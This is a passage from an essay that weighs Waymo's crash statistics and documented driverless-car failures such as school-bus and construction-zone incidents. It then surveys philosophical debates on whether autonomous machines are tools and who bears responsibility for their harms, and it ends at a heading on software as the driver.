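Counting all crashes per mile avoids the question of fault, but it makes driverless cars hard to compare with human drivers, because companies report scrapes that human drivers would ignore. Until NHTSA changed its rules in 2025, companies had to report a crash if a driverless car scraped its underside entering a car park, while about half of all crashes between human drivers go unreported.

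IIHS researchers therefore read the reports companies submitted between 2021 and 2024 and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They judged that only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes while driving with nobody at the wheel, over about 50 million miles. The researchers compared these 64 crashes with the police-reported crashes of human drivers, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same places.

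Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes that injured somebody. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only just started, the rate was 4% higher, but that figure is based on too few miles to be reliable.

Waymo's own comparison covers much more driving, 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, and counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with an airbag inflation, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The first figure is very close to the IIHS result for injuries, which is reassuring because IIHS decided for itself which crashes to count. However, both comparisons relied on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

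The reductions also differ by type of crash.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected for human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

These figures help explain why human motorists appear in so many of the 78 crash reports. Waymo's cars have avoided most of the crashes that a driver can prevent by looking properly, giving way and keeping to the speed limit. They have had less success with rear-end crashes, where the vehicle behind usually has more control. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers.

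Neither comparison covers Waymo's driving on freeways, and both come from cities with almost no snow. Waymo's driverless cars didn't use freeways during the period IIHS studied, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo's own comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets only, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare them separately.

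Driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt, which probably makes the injury figures look somewhat better. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars are not the main reason injury crashes have fallen.

Both comparisons include human drivers who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, so a lower rate than theirs doesn't show that Waymo's software drives better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. The best evidence on this comes from a study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers of recent models. The study was still awaiting peer review, and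 Waymo took part in it, but insurers have their own reasons for wanting accurate numbers.

Waymo's total crashes have risen as it has put more cars on the road. In Los Angeles County, it reported 69 in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The article also reports that the company's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of this drop may come from NHTSA's new reporting rules, which no longer require companies to report the most trivial incidents, so we can't conclude that the software is ten times safer.

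### Deaths

By October 2026 the newspaper had listed three fatal collisions involving Waymo's driverless cars, and Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. In San Francisco in January 2025, at least five vehicles collided with one another and an empty Waymo at an intersection, killing one person and an animal. It was the first fatal crash involving an autonomous car without a safety driver. In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it pulled into a parking lot. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and he or she died in hospital, according to Understanding AI. In Dallas on 7 August 2026, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

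The number may have risen since. On 16 November 2026 a truck hit two Waymos that had stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, and three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Surveillance video showed the truck travelling fast, and police thought speed had been a factor but were still investigating, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3*.

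Driverless Waymos have covered hundreds of millions of miles without causing a death. This is weak evidence for the record premise, because deaths are so rare per mile that even a fleet of average human drivers might have done the same.

#### How surprising is it that no death was Waymo's fault?

Waymo's figures for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta add up to about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. The Dallas death happened outside both that period and those areas. That leaves two deaths, and neither appears to have been Waymo's fault.

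In recent years, roughly 1.2 people have died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, we would expect about 3.3 deaths in 271 million miles. If the fleet's own drivers were at fault in half of them, the expected number of at-fault deaths would be about 1.6.

For rare, independent events, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing none as e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. Here λ is 1.63, so a fleet that drove exactly as well as average people would have a 0.20 probability of causing no deaths over this distance. The death rate and the half share are both uncertain, and the table shows how this probability changes with the death rate.

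| Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths | Expected at-fault deaths, if half | Chance of no at-fault death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 1.6 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 11% |

If the drivers were at fault in three-quarters of the deaths instead of half, the chance in the middle row would drop to about 9%. None of these chances is low enough to rule out luck.

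The right death rate for this comparison is hard to choose. The national rate includes rural highways and freeways, where people drive fast, whereas most of Waymo's miles were on city streets, which have slower traffic but more pedestrians. The national rate also counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a death goes on Waymo's record if any of its cars was in the crash. This difference can be large. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet of average drivers would therefore probably be involved in more deaths than one would expect from the national rate, though it would not necessarily cause more.

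Under the middle row's assumptions, Waymo would need to drive about 500 million miles without an at-fault death before the chance of such a record occurring by luck fell to 5%. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could reach that distance in 2027. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them gives a clearer result sooner. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over this distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. Luck can't plausibly explain a difference that large, although the limits of the comparison with human drivers still apply.

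### Failures that no motorist caused

Crash statistics leave out mistakes that hurt nobody, and traffic citations may too. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, watched a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn in front of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) reported that the officers couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver, so they told the company about the "glitch".

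#### Moving and not moving after a collision

One of the worst injuries involving a driverless car happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when another vehicle hit a woman and threw her in front of a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the side of the road.

The first collision can't explain why the car dragged the person. Pulling over after a crash is normally the right thing to do, but the software did it while the person was under the car. A human driver would probably have got out to look.

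A Waymo made the opposite mistake in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. A teenager opened the car's door while it was travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted it off. His foot was not broken. Getting out of a moving car was his own mistake, and the Waymo may not have been able to avoid his foot, but his mistake doesn't explain why the car stayed there. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo's engineers may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise. If so, that change made this crash worse, though it makes sense after most collisions.

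#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to do this. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software, after Texas officials recorded at least 19 cases in one school year. Waymo said it had installed the update by 17 November. But by late January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 23 cases, including some after the recall, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

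In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency said that most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the update. The update clearly did not solve the problem, though it may have helped. Almost a year had passed since then and Waymo's cars were driving many more miles, so the rate of incidents could have fallen while the total rose.

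In its defence, Waymo says that none of the incidents it was asked about in Austin led to a collision and that its cars handle school buses better than people do. Its chief safety officer pointed out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison would need to account for how often each encountered a stopped bus.

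One of the Austin incidents did involve a human mistake. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", according to the NTSB. Another vehicle passed the bus, and the agent then answered "No". The Waymo passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that video showed the Waymo had been the first vehicle to stop.

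Among the driverless cases, this one best supports the record premise, because the car stopped correctly and a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The agent was also a kind of operator, even though nobody was driving. But Waymo had designed a system in which one wrong answer from an agent in another state could send a car past an extended stop arm. An investigator following Reason or Dekker would ask what the agent could see, how long they had to answer, and why the software did not treat the stop arms as a reason to keep waiting.

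The agent's mistake also doesn't necessarily explain the other cases. It would explain them only if remote agents had kept giving the same wrong answer, and Waymo's recall of its software suggests that the software was the main problem.

#### Construction zones and the California freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. A couple riding in a Waymo that month said it sped up as it entered a construction zone and that police chased it, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo stopped its freeway service and in June recalled more than 3,800 vehicles.

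The company gave two possible explanations in its recall filing. The software might fail to recognise a construction zone, or it might enter one by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In the second case, a car could avoid one danger by driving into a place where people were working.

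Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

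No motorist caused these incidents, and no operator was there to correct them. Someone who defends the record premise can still blame Waymo's engineers, but nobody has identified a particular person's mistake. The low crash rates are also a weak defence, because neither safety comparison covers freeways.

Other failures have happened in unusual conditions. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were driving into flooded streets. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic when the traffic lights went out during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. After a Waymo drove through a red light into moving traffic in Dallas, the company said the light had been "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the car's lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs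 red light at busy Dallas intersection*. People also have trouble with floods and broken traffic lights, but many would have noticed that something was wrong.

#### The shutdown in Wuhan

Cars that run the same software can also fail together. In early April 2026, driverless taxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly across Wuhan. Some stopped on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

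Little is publicly known about those crashes. The Chinese government does not publish crash data for driverless cars, and Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, says that censors remove public posts about the cars' crashes and other problems. Apollo Go had announced in February that its cars had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate without the number of crashes.

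If motorists ran into the stopped taxis, a crash report could accurately record that each driver had failed to keep a safe distance, but that would do little to explain why so many had met a stationary taxi on the same day. Human drivers make mistakes all the time, but separately, so the average number of crashes per mile describes that risk fairly well. It is a much poorer guide to the risk of a fault that could stop a whole fleet at once.

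## Whether a machine that chooses its own actions is a tool

Waymo's engineers wrote the software in the car on West 8th Avenue, but none of them chose for it to stop there that day. The software selected the stop, as it selects every turn and speed. Someone who holds the tool view can accept this and still call the car a tool, while others would call it an agent. They disagree partly about the word "tool", which has several meanings that people seldom separate.

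### Four meanings of "tool"

People who call a machine a tool may mean any of the following:

- It has no goals of its own.
- It does not select its own actions.
- Its user can predict and control what it does.
- It is not a moral subject, so it can't deserve blame.

All four are true of a hammer, which may be why people run them together. They come apart in machines that do more.

| Machine | Where its goals come from | What selects its actions | Can the user predict and control it? | Can it deserve blame? |
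|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | It has none | The user | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | The householder sets a temperature | One fixed rule | Yes | No |
| Aircraft autopilot | The pilots set a height, heading or descent | Software, within narrow limits | Mostly, if the pilots know which mode is on | No |
| Driverless car | The passenger sets a destination and the company sets priorities | Software | The passenger hardly can; the company can in part | No |
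| AI agent | The user sets a task and the agent adds intermediate goals | Software, which also picks the kind of step to try | In part, depending on its permissions and on who is watching | No, on most accounts |

The phrase "goals of its own" can refer to where a goal came from or to what guides the machine's behaviour. No machine in the table has its own goals in the first sense. But a soldier ordered to take a bridge also got his goal from someone else, and people don't usually think this makes him an instrument. In *Between Hammer and Terminator*, Sileno and Zurek (2023) point out that evolution can fix purposes in living things, much as design fixes them in artefacts. A machine pursuing a goal someone gave it can also do things that person would hate. Jeong's imaginary vacuum cleaner throws out the family pet while pursuing only what its owner asked for.

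Machines choose their own actions to different degrees. A thermostat has only two choices, so whoever wrote its rule made both in advance, but nobody at Waymo could have considered beforehand every combination of van, kerb and pedestrian that its cars would meet.

Predicting what something will do is different from controlling it. Anyone can predict that a landmine will explode under a footstep, but nobody controls it once the soldiers who laid it have left. A rider can control a horse without predicting its every movement. Whether a machine is a tool also depends on who counts as its user, since a passenger can't correct a driverless car's software but the company can.

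Most philosophers who have written about blame agree that machines don't deserve it. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* gives a common reason, which is that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. An essay in The Gradient, *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, takes the minority view.

The answer about blame is the same in every row of the table, but the answers about choice and control vary. So we can't tell whether anybody controls a machine from the fact that it can't deserve blame. A dog that bites a postman doesn't deserve moral blame either, but it chose to bite, and its owner may have been unable to stop it.

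Some defenders of the tool view overlook this. They argue that a machine is a tool because it can't be guilty of anything, and that people must therefore control it, since people control their tools. This is equivocation, because "tool" first means "not a moral subject" and then means "something its user controls". Karu comes close to the same mistake when he moves from the claim that AI agents don't commit crimes to the claim that they just carry out commands.

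Margaryan is more careful. Her requirements for agency, such as the ability to reflect on one's own conduct, mostly concern what makes something a moral subject, and she presents human control as an aim. She also warns that people may come to depend on their tools. She cites the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined people setting goals while computers did routine work, but admitted that people might end up serving the machines.

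Evidence that people lost control of a machine doesn't show that the machine has a mind or purposes of its own. For example, a lorry whose brakes have failed is out of control, but it isn't an agent.

### Johnson's case that computers never act alone

The philosopher Deborah Johnson made one of the strongest cases for something like the tool view in 2006. Johnson, in *Computer systems*, starts from a standard account of action with five conditions:

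1. The agent has beliefs, desires and an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly.
3. The inner states cause the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect falls on somebody who can be helped or harmed.

Johnson accepts that computers can meet every condition except having an intention to act. If a program sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine, its internal state has caused an outward event that harms a person, but the program did not intend anything.

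Johnson explains the importance of intention with an example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both want to stop her from doing something terrible, and both have a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. Johnson argues that they differ because John freely formed an intention to act.

Some writers reply that programs that learn may also be free, because their behaviour isn't fully determined in advance. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom, which she admits is mysterious. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. If nobody can know whether a computer's states are like ours in the way that matters, we should be unsure whether computers could be moral agents.

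But she doesn't think computers are morally neutral. Designers build them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, so the designers' purposes shape whatever users do with them. When somebody uses a search engine, the results depend on both the query and the design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the order of the results influences what people see, and quotes the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who calls such technologies "active mediators". Johnson concludes that the designer, the system and the user act together, and that all three need moral scrutiny.

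Johnson's test case is a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Somebody designed the mine to explode under pressure, and soldiers buried it in a field, though nobody meant to kill this child and nobody was operating the mine when it exploded. Johnson thinks calling the explosion autonomous would be a mistake, because the word would hide the role of the people who designed and buried the mine.

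Johnson then imagines a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in them and learns which methods of breaking in work best. After a while, neither its designer nor its user can say exactly how it does this. She holds that their ignorance "makes no difference". They released something they did not fully understand, so they behaved riskily and are part of whatever it does.

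This is a good account of who should answer for the worm, but it doesn't show that anybody can stop it. Johnson writes that computers, once deployed, "can behave independently and without human intervention". Her view therefore supports blaming people for what machines do. Someone who defends the projection premise may also want to claim that people will keep control of machines, but her view gives no reason to expect that.

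*Computers as Surrogate Agents*, by Johnson and Thomas Powers, takes a middle position in which a computer acts on somebody's behalf, much as a lawyer acts for a client. This comparison fits AI agents better than the landmine does, because a lawyer pursues the client's goals but chooses many of the steps and sometimes exceeds the client's instructions.

### Bryson's worry that owners will escape

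The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is concerned more with what happens when people call a machine an agent than with how to define action. *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) uses "slaves" to mean servants that people own and that are not persons. She argues that people determine robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn. Damage done with a tool is ordinarily the operator's fault, or the manufacturer's if the tool was badly made. She sees no reason to treat a self-guiding gun as a moral agent when nobody treats a cash machine or a dishwasher as one.

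She compares blaming a robot to blaming only the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, when ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created their working environment. A more ordinary example is an unstaffed railway station. When a train misses its stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway saves on wages, but it also lowers the standard of service that people can hold it to.

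Bryson says she is asking both which description of robots is accurate and how people ought to build and sell them. Much of her essay answers the second question. For example, she argues that manufacturers have a duty to make robots to which nobody owes anything. This may be good advice, but like Margaryan's, it isn't evidence of how a given machine will behave.

On accuracy, she grants that an autonomous robot has its own motivations and its own way of making decisions, but stresses that people chose both. This argument is weaker for a robot that learns, because a company that chooses how a robot will learn does not choose everything it learns, just as parents who choose a child's school do not choose everything the child picks up there.

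Bryson is right to worry that calling a machine an agent can help a company escape blame, and Higgins has the same worry about the word "rogue". But calling it a tool can also help the company escape. If damage is ordinarily the operator's fault, people will look first at the operator, as they did with the sub-postmasters who used Horizon. Bryson would object to this use of her argument, since she wants institutions to answer for what they deploy. Even so, a company that wants to avoid blame can call its product an agent if nobody was supervising it, or a tool if somebody was.

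### Agency without a mind

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders, both then at Oxford, took the opposite side from Johnson by giving up the requirement of a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. It needs to meet three conditions:

- Interactivity: it changes its state in response to something outside it.
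- Autonomy: it can also change its state without an outside stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it does these things.

Whether something meets these criteria depends on what the observer takes into account, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. A mechanic and an insurer notice different features of the same car, and both descriptions can be correct. A Denver resident who watches Waymo's cars for a year might see their habits change and conclude that they adapt. An engineer at the company would see that an update changed the rules, and might conclude that the cars don't. Some levels suit a given purpose better than others, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary.

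This theory treats morality as a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold for a driverless car includes never passing a school bus with its stop arm out, a single violation would make the car evil. Floridi and Sanders use "evil" to mean only that the action was bad and that the car was its source, without the malice the word normally implies. People can respond by repairing, disconnecting or deleting the machine, without asking whether it feels guilty.

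Both sides accept that a computer can do harm while nobody is directing it, and neither blames the computer. They disagree about whether to assess its conduct separately from the conduct of the people who made it. Johnson replied in 2006 that any level of abstraction that leaves out these people is the wrong one for questions about moral agency. *Un-making artificial moral agents* (Johnson and Miller, 2008) goes further and argues that leaving them out is dangerous because it hides the people whom others need to hold responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) concludes that the designer of an artificial agent would carry strong moral responsibility even if the agent could rewrite its own programming.

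Johnson's side seems right about responsibility, but accident investigators have a reason to do what Floridi and Sanders recommend. To find out whether Uber's software made a mistake in Tempe, the NTSB had to study the software's behaviour separately from what Vasquez or her managers did. An investigator who thinks of the machine only as part of a person's action may never look at it closely.

Other writers have proposed standards for agency that fall in between. Sullins (2006) argues in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?* that a robot need not be a person to be a moral agent, but it must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators. It must also behave in ways that we can explain only by supposing that it tends or "intends" to do good or harm, and act as if it understood that it has responsibilities to others.

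Sileno and Zurek divide moral agency into the abilities to control one's actions, foresee their results and evaluate them. They think engineers could reproduce each of these to some extent, although evaluation is the hardest. They also distinguish applying a moral standard from choosing one. A designer could choose the standard and leave the machine to apply it, which is roughly how a driverless car works. They warn of a robot soldier that has better control and foresight than a person but very little ability to judge its actions morally, which is a reason both to fear it and not to blame it.

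### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers have argued that if people can't blame a machine, in certain cases they can't blame a person either, though they may expect to. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave the problem its name. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge of it and control over it.
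2. With an ordinary machine, somebody does. The operator is responsible when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it doesn't.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use has no fixed behaviour for a manual to describe, so neither of them can predict everything it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.
5. People will go on using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

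Matthias explains the ordinary case with a candle. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible, even for an ordinary machine. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view, we would not blame the technician for driving it into a hole. Matthias argues that learning machines will make such cases common.

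He imagines a Mars vehicle that steers itself. It photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses the records to choose its route. If it falls into a hole, the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle's choice depended on experience it gained after landing. In another example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. A lift that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its manufacturer can't remove them all without removing its ability to adapt.

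In a third example, a robot pet discovers that it can save its battery by galloping, and it runs into a small child, causing an injury. It found this method while pursuing the more general goal of performing well, and nobody had given it the goal of galloping.

The weak point is the step from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody had enough control to be responsible". The robot's manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop, but it could have foreseen that a robot that changes its own way of walking might hit a child, and it could have limited the robot's speed. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but it seems to be the main point for many accidents. Johnson's reply about risky behaviour also applies here.

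Matthias also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best doesn't rule out an error by any particular lift. He is right that this figure can't predict what happened to the executive, but a company that knows roughly how often and how badly its machines fail knows enough to decide whether to sell them. The gap then shrinks to the kinds of harm that no careful developer could have foreseen.

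#### Autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. In his main example, an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It had reasons, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify the killing. Sparrow considers three candidates:

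- The programmers designed the weapon to make its own choices. Sparrow compares them to parents, whom we don't hold responsible for what their grown children do.
- The commanding officer sent the weapon into battle but did not choose this target. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it seems to punish the officer for its choices.
- The weapon itself can't suffer, so punishing it would achieve nothing.

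Sparrow adds a premise from the ethics of war, that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong. Matthias thought people would have to accept the gap in responsibility, but Sparrow thinks it is a reason not to build the machine.

Sparrow's comparison with parents is doubtful. We excuse the parents of grown children largely because those children are responsible for themselves. If the weapon can't be responsible, its makers are more like the parents of a very young child or the owners of a dangerous dog, and we do expect such people to answer for what happens.

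### Replies to the gap

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard, 2017) objects that Sparrow's argument depends on an incoherent picture of these weapons, and that the weapons are not wrong in principle. One can put this objection as a dilemma. If the weapon really makes decisions, it should be open to blame, and if it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who made it. But this assumes that anything able to choose its own actions can also deserve blame. A dog can choose its own actions and still not deserve blame, so Sparrow's picture may be coherent even if his conclusion is wrong.

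In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. A commander may not control how the weapon selects a target but can often control whether it does unjustified harm, for example by keeping it on the ground. Officers are responsible for human subordinates in a similar way. The argument works well when the officer knows what the weapon tends to do, but less well when the officer had good reason to think it would never attack prisoners.

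Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough rank could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. This would ensure that somebody answers for the deaths, and it might make that person more cautious about deploying the weapon. However, an innocent general who agreed to take the blame still wouldn't deserve it, and would be more like a guarantor who has promised to pay someone else's debts.

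In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that we can hold someone responsible in several ways, such as judging their character, asking for their reasons or penalising them, and that if one of these makes no sense, another usually does.

In an essay on an Oxford ethics blog, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener discusses a case in which Amazon's voice assistant Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a live plug with a penny, and her mother intervened. Kiener points out that people may know that Alexa can produce bad ideas without knowing when it will or how to prevent it. He separates the duty to explain what happened from blame and from compensation. Amazon could owe the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology, even if no employee had done anything blameworthy.

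These replies show that somebody can nearly always be held accountable for what a machine does, but not that somebody always deserves blame, which was Matthias and Sparrow's worry. Harm without a culprit may not be a moral problem peculiar to machines, since people already accept that lightning and unforeseeable illnesses kill without anybody being at fault. But companies choose to build learning machines and profit from them, so they have less claim to be treated as bystanders.

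In a 2021 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that writers on the subject have mixed up four gaps. The examples in the table are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who can fairly be blamed | A car injures someone in a way that no careful engineer could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their own conduct to one another | A doctor follows a program's advice and can't tell the patient why |
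| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get explanations from public bodies | A city cuts off a family's benefits and can't say how its software reached the decision |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Each team at a company assumes that another team has tested the brakes |

Matthias was writing about the gap in culpability. The other three gaps can exist even when a culprit is easy to find, and they have different remedies. Software that engineers can inspect would help the doctor and the city, but the company with the untested brakes needs clearer duties. The gap in active responsibility is perhaps the most serious for safety, because it exists before anybody gets hurt.

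More recent work has returned to harms nobody foresaw. Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, argues in the journal *Topoi* that traditional ideas of blame fit neither AI systems nor the people around them. The systems don't form intentions or understand the moral meaning of what they do, and the people often can't anticipate how the systems will behave. According to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*, Noh draws on Floridi and others to propose that programmers, users, developers and the AI systems themselves share a duty to deal with such harms, so that errors are corrected quickly and don't recur.

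The part about people is sensible. Someone who could not have foreseen a harm can still have a duty to repair it and prevent the next one, and this work can begin before anyone settles who is to blame. It is harder to see how a system that can't understand the moral meaning of its actions could have a duty. Perhaps the idea is that engineers should build systems that detect and report their own errors, but in that case the duty is the engineers'. When responsibility is shared widely, each party may also leave the work to the others.

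### Meaningful human control and the school bus

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for people to remain in control of a machine that selects its own actions. Neither condition requires anyone to hold the steering wheel or approve each decision.

The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

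A driverless car that passes a school bus with its stop arm out fails the tracking condition. Everyone at Waymo presumably wants to protect children who may be crossing, but the car did not respond to that reason. It fails the condition even though it was following its programming, because the condition is about people's reasons rather than their code.

The Austin incident in which a remote agent gave a Waymo the wrong answer is more complicated. If "the system" means only the car, it responded to the right reason at first, by stopping. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people and procedures around a machine as part of the system. On that reading, the system failed, whether the mistake came from the software or the agent in Michigan.

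Tracing gives a different result. Before the first reports, it was perhaps debatable whether anybody at Waymo understood that its cars might miss a school bus's stop arm, although school buses are common on American roads. After the recall in December 2025, the people running the service knew about the problem, and they must have known that parents would hold them responsible for it. It is less convincing to trace responsibility to the remote agent, who must have known that a wrong answer could be dangerous but may not have known how much the car would rely on it.

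So in the incidents after the recall, some people could fairly be held responsible even though the cars were not under meaningful human control. The fact that people were to blame therefore does not prove that they were in control.

The two conditions are hard to measure. Human drivers also fail to stop for school buses, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how often a car must stop before it counts as responding to the reason. A car that stopped for 999 buses in 1,000 would surely be responding to it to some degree, but a school district might still find one failure in 1,000 unacceptable.

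A company could also satisfy the tracing condition too easily. It could train one manager to understand the cars thoroughly and have the manager accept responsibility for them in writing, but give the manager no power to take them off the road. If a car then hit a child, everyone would know whom to blame, but the manager would be another of Elish's moral crumple zones.

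## Whom the law holds responsible

Courts need a defendant who can pay damages, obey an order or go to prison. A car can do none of these, so when its software causes harm, the law holds a person or a company responsible. Lawmakers have to choose which one, and their choices vary from place to place.

The law could also have held the machine responsible. In English law, an object that killed somebody used to be a "deodand", and the Crown could claim it or its value. After a fatal train crash near Reading in 1841, a coroner's jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and its trucks. Parliament abolished the practice in 1846. The jurors presumably didn't think the engine had a mind, and any money would have come from the railway company.

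The law also holds people responsible for others who make their own decisions. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, but this doesn't make the employee a tool. Companies can be defendants too, although they have no minds apart from those of the people in them. So holding people and companies responsible for what software does is poor evidence that the software is only a tool, because they could be held responsible in the same way if it were more like an employee.

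### Software as the driver

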